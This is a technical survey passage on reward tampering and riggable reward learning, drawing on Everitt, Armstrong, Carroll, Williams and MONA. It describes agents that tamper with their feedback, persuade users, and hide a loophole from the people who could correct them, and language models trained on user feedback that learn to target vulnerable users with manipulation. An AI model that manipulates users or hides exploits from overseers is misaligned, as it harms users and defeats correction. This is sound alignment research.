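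In the paper's gridworld, rocks and diamonds are each worth either 1 or −1 to the user, at random. An expert reports the true values. A fool, who is happy with anything, reports 1 for both. Suppose the agent has time to visit either the expert or the fool and then deliver up to one rock and one diamond. If it visits the expert, it delivers only what the user wants and earns an average reward of 1. If it visits the fool, it delivers both and earns 2 according to the reward function it has learnt, but the true reward averages 0. An agent with a naive reward model therefore visits the fool.

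Everitt and colleagues also imagine an AI that runs a city according to residents' clicks on a website. It discovers that it can submit clicks itself, and soon approves everything it does, including submitting the clicks. In another example, a robot learns from a button on its head, and finds that it can press the button by banging its head against a wall.

Having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function isn't enough to fix this if the agent foresees that new feedback will change what it does later. In a variant where the expert and the fool chase the agent, it runs away from both. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other.

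An agent that plans as if its present reward function will last forever has no reason to seek or avoid either the expert or the fool, but it may meet one by chance. The designers have to make sure that it is much more likely to meet the expert, and that a single meeting with the fool doesn't lead it to keep returning to him.

### Inferring what the user wants

The paper describes two remedies that let an agent plan for new feedback. The first replaces the naive reward model with Bayesian inference about Θ*, the user's true reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning in a later revision. The agent's reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*), which it never observes, and the user's data matter only as evidence about Θ*.

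The inference needs a prior over Θ* and a likelihood, P(Dₜ | Θ*, Sₜ), which is the probability that a user who wants Θ* would supply the data Dₜ in the state Sₜ. The state includes anything the agent has done to the feedback. Since the fool gives the same answer whatever Θ* is, his answer tells the agent nothing. Visiting him is now worth 0 and visiting the expert is worth 1. More generally, conservation of expected evidence gives

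E[P(Θ* | S₁, …, Sₘ, D₁, …, Dₘ) | π] = P(Θ*)

for every policy π, where m is the last step.

The revised paper lists three assumptions behind this remedy: the data can affect the world only through the agent's actions, the user's wishes reveal nothing about how the world works, and the reward does not depend directly on the data. Under these assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about Θ*. The first assumption can easily fail. For example, if a company publishes its users' ratings, high ratings may bring in customers, and an agent whose goal is to attract them has a reason to inflate the ratings.

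### A persuasive question

In one of the paper's examples, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so before asking its user what she would like, it tells her that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife.

Suppose the robot can bring either three rocks or one diamond. The user wants only one of the two kinds, and each item of that kind is worth 1 to her. The robot gives each preference a probability of 1/2 and treats her answer as 90% reliable. If it asks a neutral question, her answer is equally likely to move its probability for rocks to 0.9 or 0.1, so the average stays at 0.5.

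Now suppose the suggestive question always makes her say "rocks". If the robot's inference ignores persuasion, its probability for rocks is sure to rise to 0.9, so the learning process is riggable. If its inference accounts for persuasion, she would say "rocks" whatever she wanted, and Bayes' rule gives

P(wants rocks | says "rocks") = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

Her statement carries no information. The table shows what each plan is worth by the robot's own estimate.

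| Question | Inference ignores persuasion | Inference accounts for persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Suggestive | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The last column also shows what the user gets on average. A robot that doesn't account for persuasion asks the suggestive question and expects 2.7 but delivers 1.5, which is no better than not asking.

This can happen even when persuasion sometimes fails. If the suggestive question works half the time, and she otherwise answers as she would answer a neutral question, she says "rocks" with probability 0.75. The first robot's average belief then rises to 0.7. The second robot's belief rises only to about 0.63 when she says "rocks" and falls to 0.1 when she says "diamonds", so its average stays at 0.5.

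The first robot has to know that the question is persuasive when it plans, but ignore this when it interprets the answer. That can happen if separate components do the planning and the learning, as with the two sets of beliefs in VRL. In contrast, a single Bayesian reasoner that mistakenly thinks the wording makes no difference expects "diamonds" half the time whichever question it asks. It values both questions at 1.8, so it has no incentive to persuade her. But if it happens to use the suggestive wording, it will become 90% sure that she wants rocks, even if she wants a diamond.

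A mistaken likelihood, like a mistaken model in counterfactual learning, gives the agent no motive to tamper but can still lead it to the wrong goal. In the gridworld, if the likelihood treats the fool and the expert as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

The agent can't learn the likelihood from data alone, because it never observes Θ*. If a hundred users in a row answer "rocks" to the suggestive question, the agent can't tell whether they all want rocks or the question is persuasive. A designer could derive the likelihood by assuming that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. But Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has corrupted, since a manipulated answer needn't be rational.

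The other remedy, the counterfactual reward function, needs less knowledge of this kind. If the safe policy is to ask neutrally, the robot has to predict how the user would have answered a neutral question. It can learn how people answer neutral questions by asking some. It would learn nothing about the user's neutral answer from a suggestive question, so it asks the neutral one. It can then accept her answer as given, because the safe policy involves no persuasion. However, if she misspeaks, as she does one time in ten, the robot treats the mistake as her wish.

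### How the two models correspond

Armstrong translated this model into the language of learning processes. An observation in the 2020 paper becomes a state together with some data. The data determine the reward function, which then scores the states. The 2020 paper doesn't make this split, and any part of the history can determine the reward function or be scored by it.

| Feedback-tampering model | Learning-process model |
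|---|---|
| State and data | Observation |
| Rule for estimating the reward function from the data | ρ |
| Workings of the world, together with Θ* | Environment μ |
| The same pair, if the process is uninfluenceable | μ together with η |

In the last row, the pairs correspond as wholes, but their individual members do not. Armstrong notes that μ contains more information than the workings of the world alone, because it also includes how this particular user would answer. He also notes that η contains less information than Θ*, because it is only a rule for determining the right reward function from μ.

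The rocks example has two environments, one where the user wants rocks and one where the user wants a diamond, and η assigns the matching reward function to each. With this η, the inference that accounts for persuasion is uninfluenceable. No choice of η makes the inference that ignores persuasion uninfluenceable, because its conclusions after neutral answers already require this same assignment. Under that assignment, the probability of rocks after the suggestive question must be 0.5, but the inference gives 0.9.

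Armstrong also has to extend ρ to unfinished histories, since the agents in the other model collect rewards at every step. With a naive reward model, each reward depends on the reward function at that step, as it did for the household robot that collected 1.05 by switching goals halfway through. Using this method instead of scoring by the final reward function matters only if the process is riggable.

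Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions are both uninfluenceable in the 2020 sense, as long as the agent's model includes the user's wishes and responses. However, the revised paper describes them as ways to keep the *expected* output of learning the same whatever the agent does. It attributes the name "uninfluenceable" to Armstrong and colleagues, but they call this property unriggability. The description is too weak for these designs, because it also fits the chess player that inverts its reward.

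The causal diagrams capture uninfluenceability, the stronger property, because they show no path from the agent's actions to the reward function. Unriggability alone allows such a path if its effects cancel out on average, so a diagram without probabilities couldn't show it. Carey compares unriggability to a zero average treatment effect and uninfluenceability to a zero *individual* treatment effect.

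### When preferences change

Both remedies assume that there is a fixed Θ* to learn about. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects their judgement, including beliefs and emotions. It can change along with the rest of the world:

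T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current state, the current cognitive state and the agent's action. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so one person may judge the same event differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

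"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" uses as its main example an AI that can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob never wants to see such material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he becomes one, he always wants to see it, even if he later stops being one. No policy is best according to both his original and his later preferences.

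To say whether an AI has influenced somebody, Carroll and colleagues compare its policy π with a policy of doing nothing, π_noop. The policy influences the reward if

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

where H is the number of steps. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the reward.

This definition compares probabilities, so it has the same gap as unriggability. Suppose a fan would support white if a coin landed heads and black if it landed tails. If an AI swapped these loyalties, the fan would still have a probability of 1/2 of supporting each color. The AI hasn't influenced the fan by this definition, although it has reversed what the fan wants however the coin lands.

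Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column below shows whether each objective is influenceable, that is, whether the agent's actions can affect which reward function scores them.

| Objective | What scores the agent | Can the agent affect it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's reward function at each step | Yes | Encourages changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
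| Final reward | Their reward function at the end | Yes | Ignores how they judged things before the influence |
| Initial reward | Their reward function at the start | No | Can lock in their early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The reward functions they would have had if the agent had done nothing | No | Gives up on helping them improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time reward, but only for policies that do not influence the reward | Only in ways the definition misses | May permit little except inaction |
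| Myopic reward | Their present reward function, with planning one step ahead | Not within the step | Ignores long-term harm and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | No | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | The reward functions of all reachable cognitive states | No | May permit only inaction |

Everitt and colleagues' naive reward model is closest to real-time reward, if the data track what the user currently wants. Natural shifts is a form of counterfactual learning with inaction as the default policy. Initial and privileged reward are also uninfluenceable, because initial reward depends on a fact about the start of the episode and privileged reward depends on a choice the designers make beforehand.

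Yet an agent with an uninfluenceable goal may still change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function motivates him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, which has a reward of −10 per step under his new reward function, but the assistant keeps encouraging him. The natural-shifts objective has the same result. The assistant changes Derek because doing so serves the goal it already has, not because it is trying to obtain an easier one.

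Uninfluenceability can also prevent a welcome change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, an AI with the initial-reward objective will keep him one. If he recovers by chance, the AI will turn him back. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not help, because while he is a conspiracy theorist he will ask to stay one.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, takes a different approach. It accepts a policy only if every reachable cognitive state rates it at least as highly as inaction:

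EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to R_θ. The policy must also be Pareto efficient, so no other policy may be better for one θ without being worse for another. This rules out sacrificing reward with certainty, since a policy that does so is worse than some alternative by every reward function. It allows an AI to influence people when all their possible selves would approve. In Bob's case they disagree so sharply that only inaction qualifies.

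No property of the learning process can determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story in Bob's example can make the influence seem desirable, even if the mathematics stays the same. They suspect there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. They are still "cautiously optimistic", because people help one another acceptably without such a notion.

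### What training rewards

The theory describes an agent that knows its learning process ρ and takes it into account when planning. A language model can become manipulative without containing anything like ρ or representing what its users want, because reinforcement learning makes higher-reward outputs more likely.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings modelled on practical uses. The models reliably learnt extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learnt to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

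Such targeting can easily go unnoticed. If manipulation turned every vulnerable user's thumbs-down into a thumbs-up, overall approval would rise by only two percentage points. An auditor who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that this kind of feedback can teach a model to manipulate, but not how often the manipulation would work on real users.

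As with the child who asks its mother, whether this counts as rigging depends on what the designers meant the feedback to be. If high ratings are the goal, the process is trivially uninfluenceable. The agent's behavior is tampering only if the ratings are meant as evidence of what users want. The revised paper by Everitt and colleagues makes the same point about its own definition of tampering, which is breaking conditions that the user assumes will hold, such as the agent leaving the feedback alone. An ordinary description of states, actions and rewards doesn't include those conditions.

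The theory can't predict what a particular trained model will do, but it can identify what the training rewards, and the models in Williams and Carroll's experiments learnt to exploit this. Williams and Carroll also discuss continuing safety training and using other language models as judges to filter out problematic outputs during training. Neither makes the underlying process unriggable, because the model still earns reward through users' reactions, and any manipulation the judge misses is still rewarded.

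Collecting the feedback beforehand makes the process uninfluenceable once designers have frozen the reward model, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the outputs may already have influenced the people who judged them. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard training on human preferences to the final-reward objective, in which the evaluation comes after the influence. The frozen reward model will reward flattery or a confident tone if these swayed the judges.

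### Shorter horizons and approval

Another option is to limit how far ahead training rewards the model for planning. With a horizon of one step, an agent that maximises real-time reward would leave Bob alone, because his first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100. Each later exposure scores 100, so influencing him increases total reward over any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the average long-run reward after the change can be higher than any the agent could get without it, a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive for influence.

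A shorter horizon isn't always safer, though. A recommender system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which raises engagement now and erodes users' trust later. A system with a longer horizon would account for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive for influence.

*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep the short horizon without losing all foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises only

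rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The foresight comes from the overseer, and the agent gets no credit for what its action actually leads to later.

In the rocks example, ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the suggestive question because the rocks score well afterwards. Under MONA, the question earns nothing immediately, so its reward depends on the overseer. An overseer who understood the example would approve of the neutral question, which improves the robot's prospects from 1.5 to 1.8, and give the suggestive one no credit. An overseer who foresaw that clickbait would reduce trust could also mark it down.

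MONA makes the learning process neither unriggable nor uninfluenceable, because an agent's actions can still change what the overseer later approves of. It removes the reward for doing this over several steps. This resembles the agent that plans as if its reward function will never change, which also leaves the learning process unchanged but removes the incentive to exploit it. MONA limits only the planning that the optimisation itself produces, so a model may still carry out longer plans that it learnt in some other way.

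Manipulation within a single step remains possible, because training will reinforce a reply that wins the overseer's approval through flattery. *MONA* presents this as a deliberate tradeoff, on the grounds that single-step reward hacking is easier to address than multi-step strategies. The tradeoff depends on the overseer recognising manipulative replies, and some of Williams and Carroll's simulated users did not recognise them.

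## Impossibility results and the cost in learning

MONA allows some manipulation within a single step so that people can train the system by approval. Requiring an unriggable process instead limits what an agent can learn and how far people can correct it.

### Nothing to learn in a known world

If an agent is certain which deterministic environment it is in, an unriggable process must assign the same expected reward function to every history the agent can reach. This follows from Armstrong and colleagues' definition, though they don't derive it.

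Such an agent can still ask questions, but no answer will change its expected goal. Unriggable learning therefore needs observations that the agent can't predict. (A random environment can supply them even if the agent knows all its probabilities, for example when a person will decide by tossing a coin.)

An agent can't expect to learn much from an observation it can predict fairly well. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its mother will say "banker", and her answer determines its goal. Because its goal can't change in expectation, it must already be 0.99R_B + 0.01R_D. Hearing "banker" changes each weight by only 0.01, while hearing "doctor" changes each by 0.99.

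An agent loses nothing by acting early on an answer it can foresee. The counterfactual agent in the gridworld did this when it took the money without visiting a mother who was certain to say "banker". Simpler learning rules can be riggable. The standard gridworld agent, for example, gives R_B and R_D equal weight until it hears an answer. If the parents will say "banker" with probability p, the agent's expected reward function is pR_B + (1 − p)R_D if it asks and (R_B + R_D)/2 if it doesn't. The two are equal only when p is 1/2, so the process becomes riggable as soon as the agent can predict its parents' answer better than chance.

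Better prediction can then make the agent do worse. Suppose the parents always agree and their answer is correct. The standard agent values asking the father at 9p + 0.7 and going straight for the money at 4.9, so it asks only if p is above about 0.47. If p is 0.3 and the agent knows this, it takes the money, which earns an average of 2.9 by the correct reward function. An agent that didn't know this and still put p at 1/2 would have asked, earning an average of 3.4.

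The designer could fix this by replacing the equal weights with p and 1 − p, but the weights would have to change again whenever the agent learnt something new about its parents. A rule that updated the weights correctly each time would be Bayesian inference about what the parents would say, which is uninfluenceable learning. This is why *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* calls processes that are unriggable but not uninfluenceable "specific and unstable".

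The same limit applies to the household robot with two levers. If cooking is the right goal after some complete histories and washing is right after others, no estimate can be both Bayesian and independent of policy. The designer can get both properties only by making the same goal right after every history, which amounts to disconnecting the levers.

### Correcting the agent while it runs

People may want this kind of control themselves. If the latest instruction always overrides earlier ones, they can correct their mistakes. But Armstrong and colleagues assert that a learning process that people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". They don't prove this, but a simple case shows why it is plausible.

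Suppose the agent starts with the reward function R₁, and people can replace it with a different one, R₂. If they do so with probability c(π) when the agent follows the policy π, the average reward function is

(1 − c(π)) · R₁ + c(π) · R₂

This process is unriggable only if c(π) is the same for every policy. But people want to step in only when the agent misbehaves, so a useful correction mechanism makes c(π) depend on the policy.

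The claim has exceptions, which may be why it says "almost". People might make the change at noon whatever the agent did. If they could choose among several corrections, the effects might also cancel out on average, as they do for the chess player that inverts its reward.

To see what the agent gains from this kind of rigging, suppose R₁ gives 10 for using a loophole and 4 for honest work. Anyone who notices the agent using the loophole will replace R₁ with R₂, which gives 0 for the loophole and 4 for honest work. The agent can hide what it is doing. This reduces its reward by 1 and lowers the chance that people notice from 1 to 0.1.

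| Plan | Expected score by the reward function in force at the end | Score by the reward function people would choose if they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Use the loophole openly | 0 | 0 |
| Use the loophole and hide it | 8 | −1 |

An agent scored by the middle column hides the loophole from the people who could correct it. The last column describes an uninfluenceable process, in which R₂ is correct because people would object to the loophole, even if they never find out about it. An agent scored this way works honestly, but its designers must specify beforehand how to determine what people would choose if they knew about the loophole. If the designers get that rule wrong and keep the power to change it later, the agent again has a reason to influence whether they use that power.

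Carroll and colleagues give an example in which it isn't clear which of a user's instructions an AI assistant should follow. Alice has health problems, so she tells her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. An assistant bound by her first instruction can't gain by changing her mind, but it also can't respond if she changes her mind herself for good reasons. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well.

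Fixing the goal early can also do harm. In another of their examples, designers fit a therapy chatbot's reward model to Charlie's preferences before Charlie starts using it. Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, and the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

A therapy chatbot or a teaching assistant is useful largely because it changes people. But when Carroll and colleagues forbid a system from influencing what people want, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

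### An algebraic repair

A designer can make a riggable process unriggable by adding correction terms to the reward functions it produces. Armstrong and colleagues describe the method in an appendix, and it requires a default policy π₀. Let e_ρ(h, π₀, ξ) be the average reward function that the original process would produce if the agent followed π₀ from history h onward.

1. Set the initial goal to G(h₀) = e_ρ(h₀, π₀, ξ).
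2. For each action a that the agent could take after h, calculate the correction

   T(ha) = G(h) − Σₒ P(o | ha, ξ) · e_ρ(hao, π₀, ξ)

3. When the agent sees o, set the new goal to G(hao) = e_ρ(hao, π₀, ξ) + T(ha). Repeat until the episode ends.
4. Add the last correction to every reward function that ρ might return after the complete history.

If an action would shift the average goal, T shifts it back by the same amount. The average of G(hao) over the possible observations is therefore G(h) whichever action the agent takes, so the repaired process is unriggable.

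The appendix includes a one-step example with two reward functions, R and R′. If the agent takes action a, it always learns R. If it takes a′, it learns R after seeing o and R′ after seeing o′, and the two observations are equally likely. Let the default policy be to take a. The original average is then R after a and (R + R′)/2 after a′, so a needs no correction and the correction for a′ is

T(a′) = R − (R + R′)/2 = (R − R′)/2

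| History | Original reward function | Repaired reward function |
|---|---|---|
| a, then either observation | R | R |
| a′, then o | R | (3/2)R − (1/2)R′ |
| a′, then o′ | R′ | (1/2)R + (1/2)R′ |

The average is now R after either action. But (3/2)R − (1/2)R′ is not a mixture of the two original functions, because one of its weights is negative. Suppose R rewards the household robot for cooking and R′ rewards it for washing. After a′ and o, the robot would lose 0.25 for washing away the mud splatter, a task for which R′ gives 0.5. If R′ also penalised spills and R ignored them, the robot would be rewarded for spilling things.

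Weights such as 3/2 and −1/2 also appeared when Armstrong and colleagues turned an unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one. They were harmless there because they averaged out, leaving the agent's expected goal after each history unchanged. The repair, however, changes the goal itself, so an agent that sees o after a′ will pursue (3/2)R − (1/2)R′.

In this example, making a′ the default avoids the problem. The initial goal is then (R + R′)/2, and the repair leaves both results of a′ unchanged. It changes the result of a to (R + R′)/2, an ordinary mixture. The agent can still learn by taking a′, but it can no longer make R the correct goal by taking a.

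The earlier example of the child shows how the repair differs from counterfactual learning. The prior gives BD a probability of 0.4, DB 0.1, and BB and DD 0.25 each. The default is to ask the mother, and the table gives the child's expected goal if it asks its father instead.

| Father's answer | Original process | Counterfactual learning | Algebraic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banker" (probability 0.35) | R_B | 0.71R_B + 0.29R_D | 1.3R_B − 0.3R_D |
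| "Doctor" (probability 0.65) | R_D | 0.62R_B + 0.38R_D | 0.3R_B + 0.7R_D |

Both remedies bring the average to 0.65R_B + 0.35R_D, the same as if the child had asked its mother. Counterfactual learning does this by treating the father's answer as weak evidence of what the mother would say. The repair lets his answer move the goal as far as it did originally, regardless of what the answer is evidence of, and then adds 0.3(R_B − R_D) to both results.

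The repair also doesn't prevent manipulation that leaves the average goal unchanged. The chess player's average goal is already the same whether or not it inverts its reward, so every correction is zero and the player still loses on purpose.

### What the answers cost

Even when a process is uninfluenceable, the agent may lose more reward by learning than it gains. In the gridworld, when the counterfactual agent had no idea what the mother would say, asking her was worth 5.0, slightly more than the 4.9 for going straight for the money.

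This result is fragile. If the board were wider and the mother stood one square further away, the visit would take two more turns, each reducing the reward by 0.1. Asking would then be worth 4.8, so the agent would take the money without learning anything, and half the time that would be the wrong object. This would be its best available choice, even though its designers had built the process so that the agent would learn.

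It could ask the father, who is closer, but only if his answer were good evidence of hers. If he agrees with her with probability r, whatever she would say, asking him and obeying is worth 5.5r − 0.3, which is more than 4.9 only if r is above about 0.945.

Counterfactual oracles limit learning more directly, because they learn only from questions whose answers nobody reads. If an oracle needs 1,000 scored answers and people erase 1% of them at random, they will have to ask about 100,000 questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke plot the results of their company experiment against the number of erased episodes, so their graph doesn't show the total number of questions needed.

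Raising the erasure rate to 10% would cut the total to about 10,000 questions, but people would lose one answer in ten. Batching questions doesn't change the total. With ten questions per episode, the oracle needs only 100 erased episodes, but at the original erasure rate people still have to ask roughly 100,000 questions to get them. They could cut the total further by training the oracle on questions whose answers they never intend to read, as long as these resemble the questions they care about.

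Erasure also limits what kind of judgement people can use. Suppose people want to know which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. For an oracle that chooses from a short list of safe answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project it names and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People can make this comparison entirely subjectively. A counterfactual oracle can't be rewarded this way, because after an erasure nobody knows which project it named. An automatic system has to calculate the oracle's score, so people must define success precisely before they ask.

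### Specifying η in advance

Uninfluenceable learning needs a similar definition for every goal the agent might have. The designer has to supply η, the probability that each reward function is right in each environment. The gridworld has four environments, so the researchers could write η out by hand. That soon becomes impossible, because with just two actions and two observations, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic environments lasting ten steps, a number with 616 digits.

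The designer therefore needs a general rule, such as "the right reward function is the one the mother would name". But a deterministic environment is only a table of observations, none of them labelled "mother". Connecting such words to things in the world is called the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong and colleagues say that fully defining many uninfluenceable reward functions could require solving this problem, which they leave outside their paper's scope.

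An obvious alternative is to let people's behaviour determine the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't do this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner p covers all the person's skills, habits and biases. A system that watches the person can learn their policy π, but it has to infer p and the reward R together. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows π and the environment perfectly, so further observation can't help.

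Any reward function R is compatible with any policy π. The proof is that, for any π, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The same behaviour can therefore be explained in several ways.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| p, a realistic mix of skill and bias | R | They pursue R imperfectly |
| −p, which treats any reward function as p would treat its negative | −R | They want the opposite and reliably fail to get it |
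| One that ignores the reward function | 0 | They want nothing |
| Greedy, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π, which gives 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else | They want to do exactly what they do |

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the last two explanations are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can build them from π. The explanation with −R is about as simple as the realistic one, since it only adds two minus signs.

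These results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the realistic explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic explanation is much more complex than the strange ones, because a realistic planner would have to specify how strong each bias is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To separate the bias from the preference, a system would need to know how much the digits mattered for each person and product.

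In terms of η, each explanation is a different possible environment, and all of them predict the same behaviour in every situation. No history can therefore change their relative probabilities, which stay where the prior put them. If R and −R are equally likely, the expected reward function is

(1/2) · R + (1/2) · (−R) = 0

so an agent that understood the person's behaviour perfectly would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Even a slight preference for the realistic planner over its negative would be enough to restore R, though on a smaller scale. But if the prior favoured R_π, an agent acting in the person's place would copy what they do, including their mistakes. All these processes are uninfluenceable.

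The choice of explanation also affects what counts as manipulation. An appendix to the paper suggests that an agent may be manipulating someone if it pushes them into situations where they act badly by their own reward function. Under R_π, whatever a person does is best by their own reward function, so nothing would count as manipulation by this test.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. Observation can't supply these. They don't consider this hopeless, since people often agree about what another person wants and when that person is being irrational. People must therefore share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, and a system might need only a few of these to infer the rest from data. The gridworld researchers made one such assumption by stipulating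 that the mother's word is correct.

### Almost unriggable processes

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify at run time. *Reward function learning the value function* likewise proposes accepting a little manipulation in exchange for a lot of useful learning. Neither proposal specifies how much manipulation to allow.

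In the child example, one possible measure is δ, the amount by which asking the mother instead of the father raises the probability that the child becomes a banker. Banking is worth 9 more than medicine, so the child will accept any penalty below 9δ for asking her, which is 0.09 if δ is 0.01. If banking were worth 1,000 instead of 10, that limit would rise to 9.99. A small δ therefore limits the child's incentive only if the designer also limits the rewards.

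This measure misses the chess player, whose δ is zero. A stricter measure is calculated separately for each environment, assuming deterministic environments and a fixed default policy. In each environment, d is the largest change the agent could make to the score of any complete history by learning its goal under a policy other than the default. D is the average of d over the prior.

For any plan, the value under the original process and the value under counterfactual learning differ by at most D. An agent that picks the best plan under the original process can therefore lose at most 2D to manipulation, compared with the best plan under counterfactual learning and measured by value under counterfactual learning.

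For example, suppose an agent must ask one parent before it acts, the parents disagree in 2% of environments, and the two reward functions never differ by more than 10. D is then at most 0.2, and the agent loses at most 0.4. For the chess player, inverting changes the score of every game by 1, so D is 1. The bound on the loss is then 2, which rules out no possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

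To use this bound, a designer would first have to estimate how far the agent could shift people's answers in each environment, which is hard if the agent is persuasive. The existing conditions allow no such tolerance. Under Carroll and colleagues' constraint, a policy fails if it changes the probability of any sequence of cognitive states by even one in a million.
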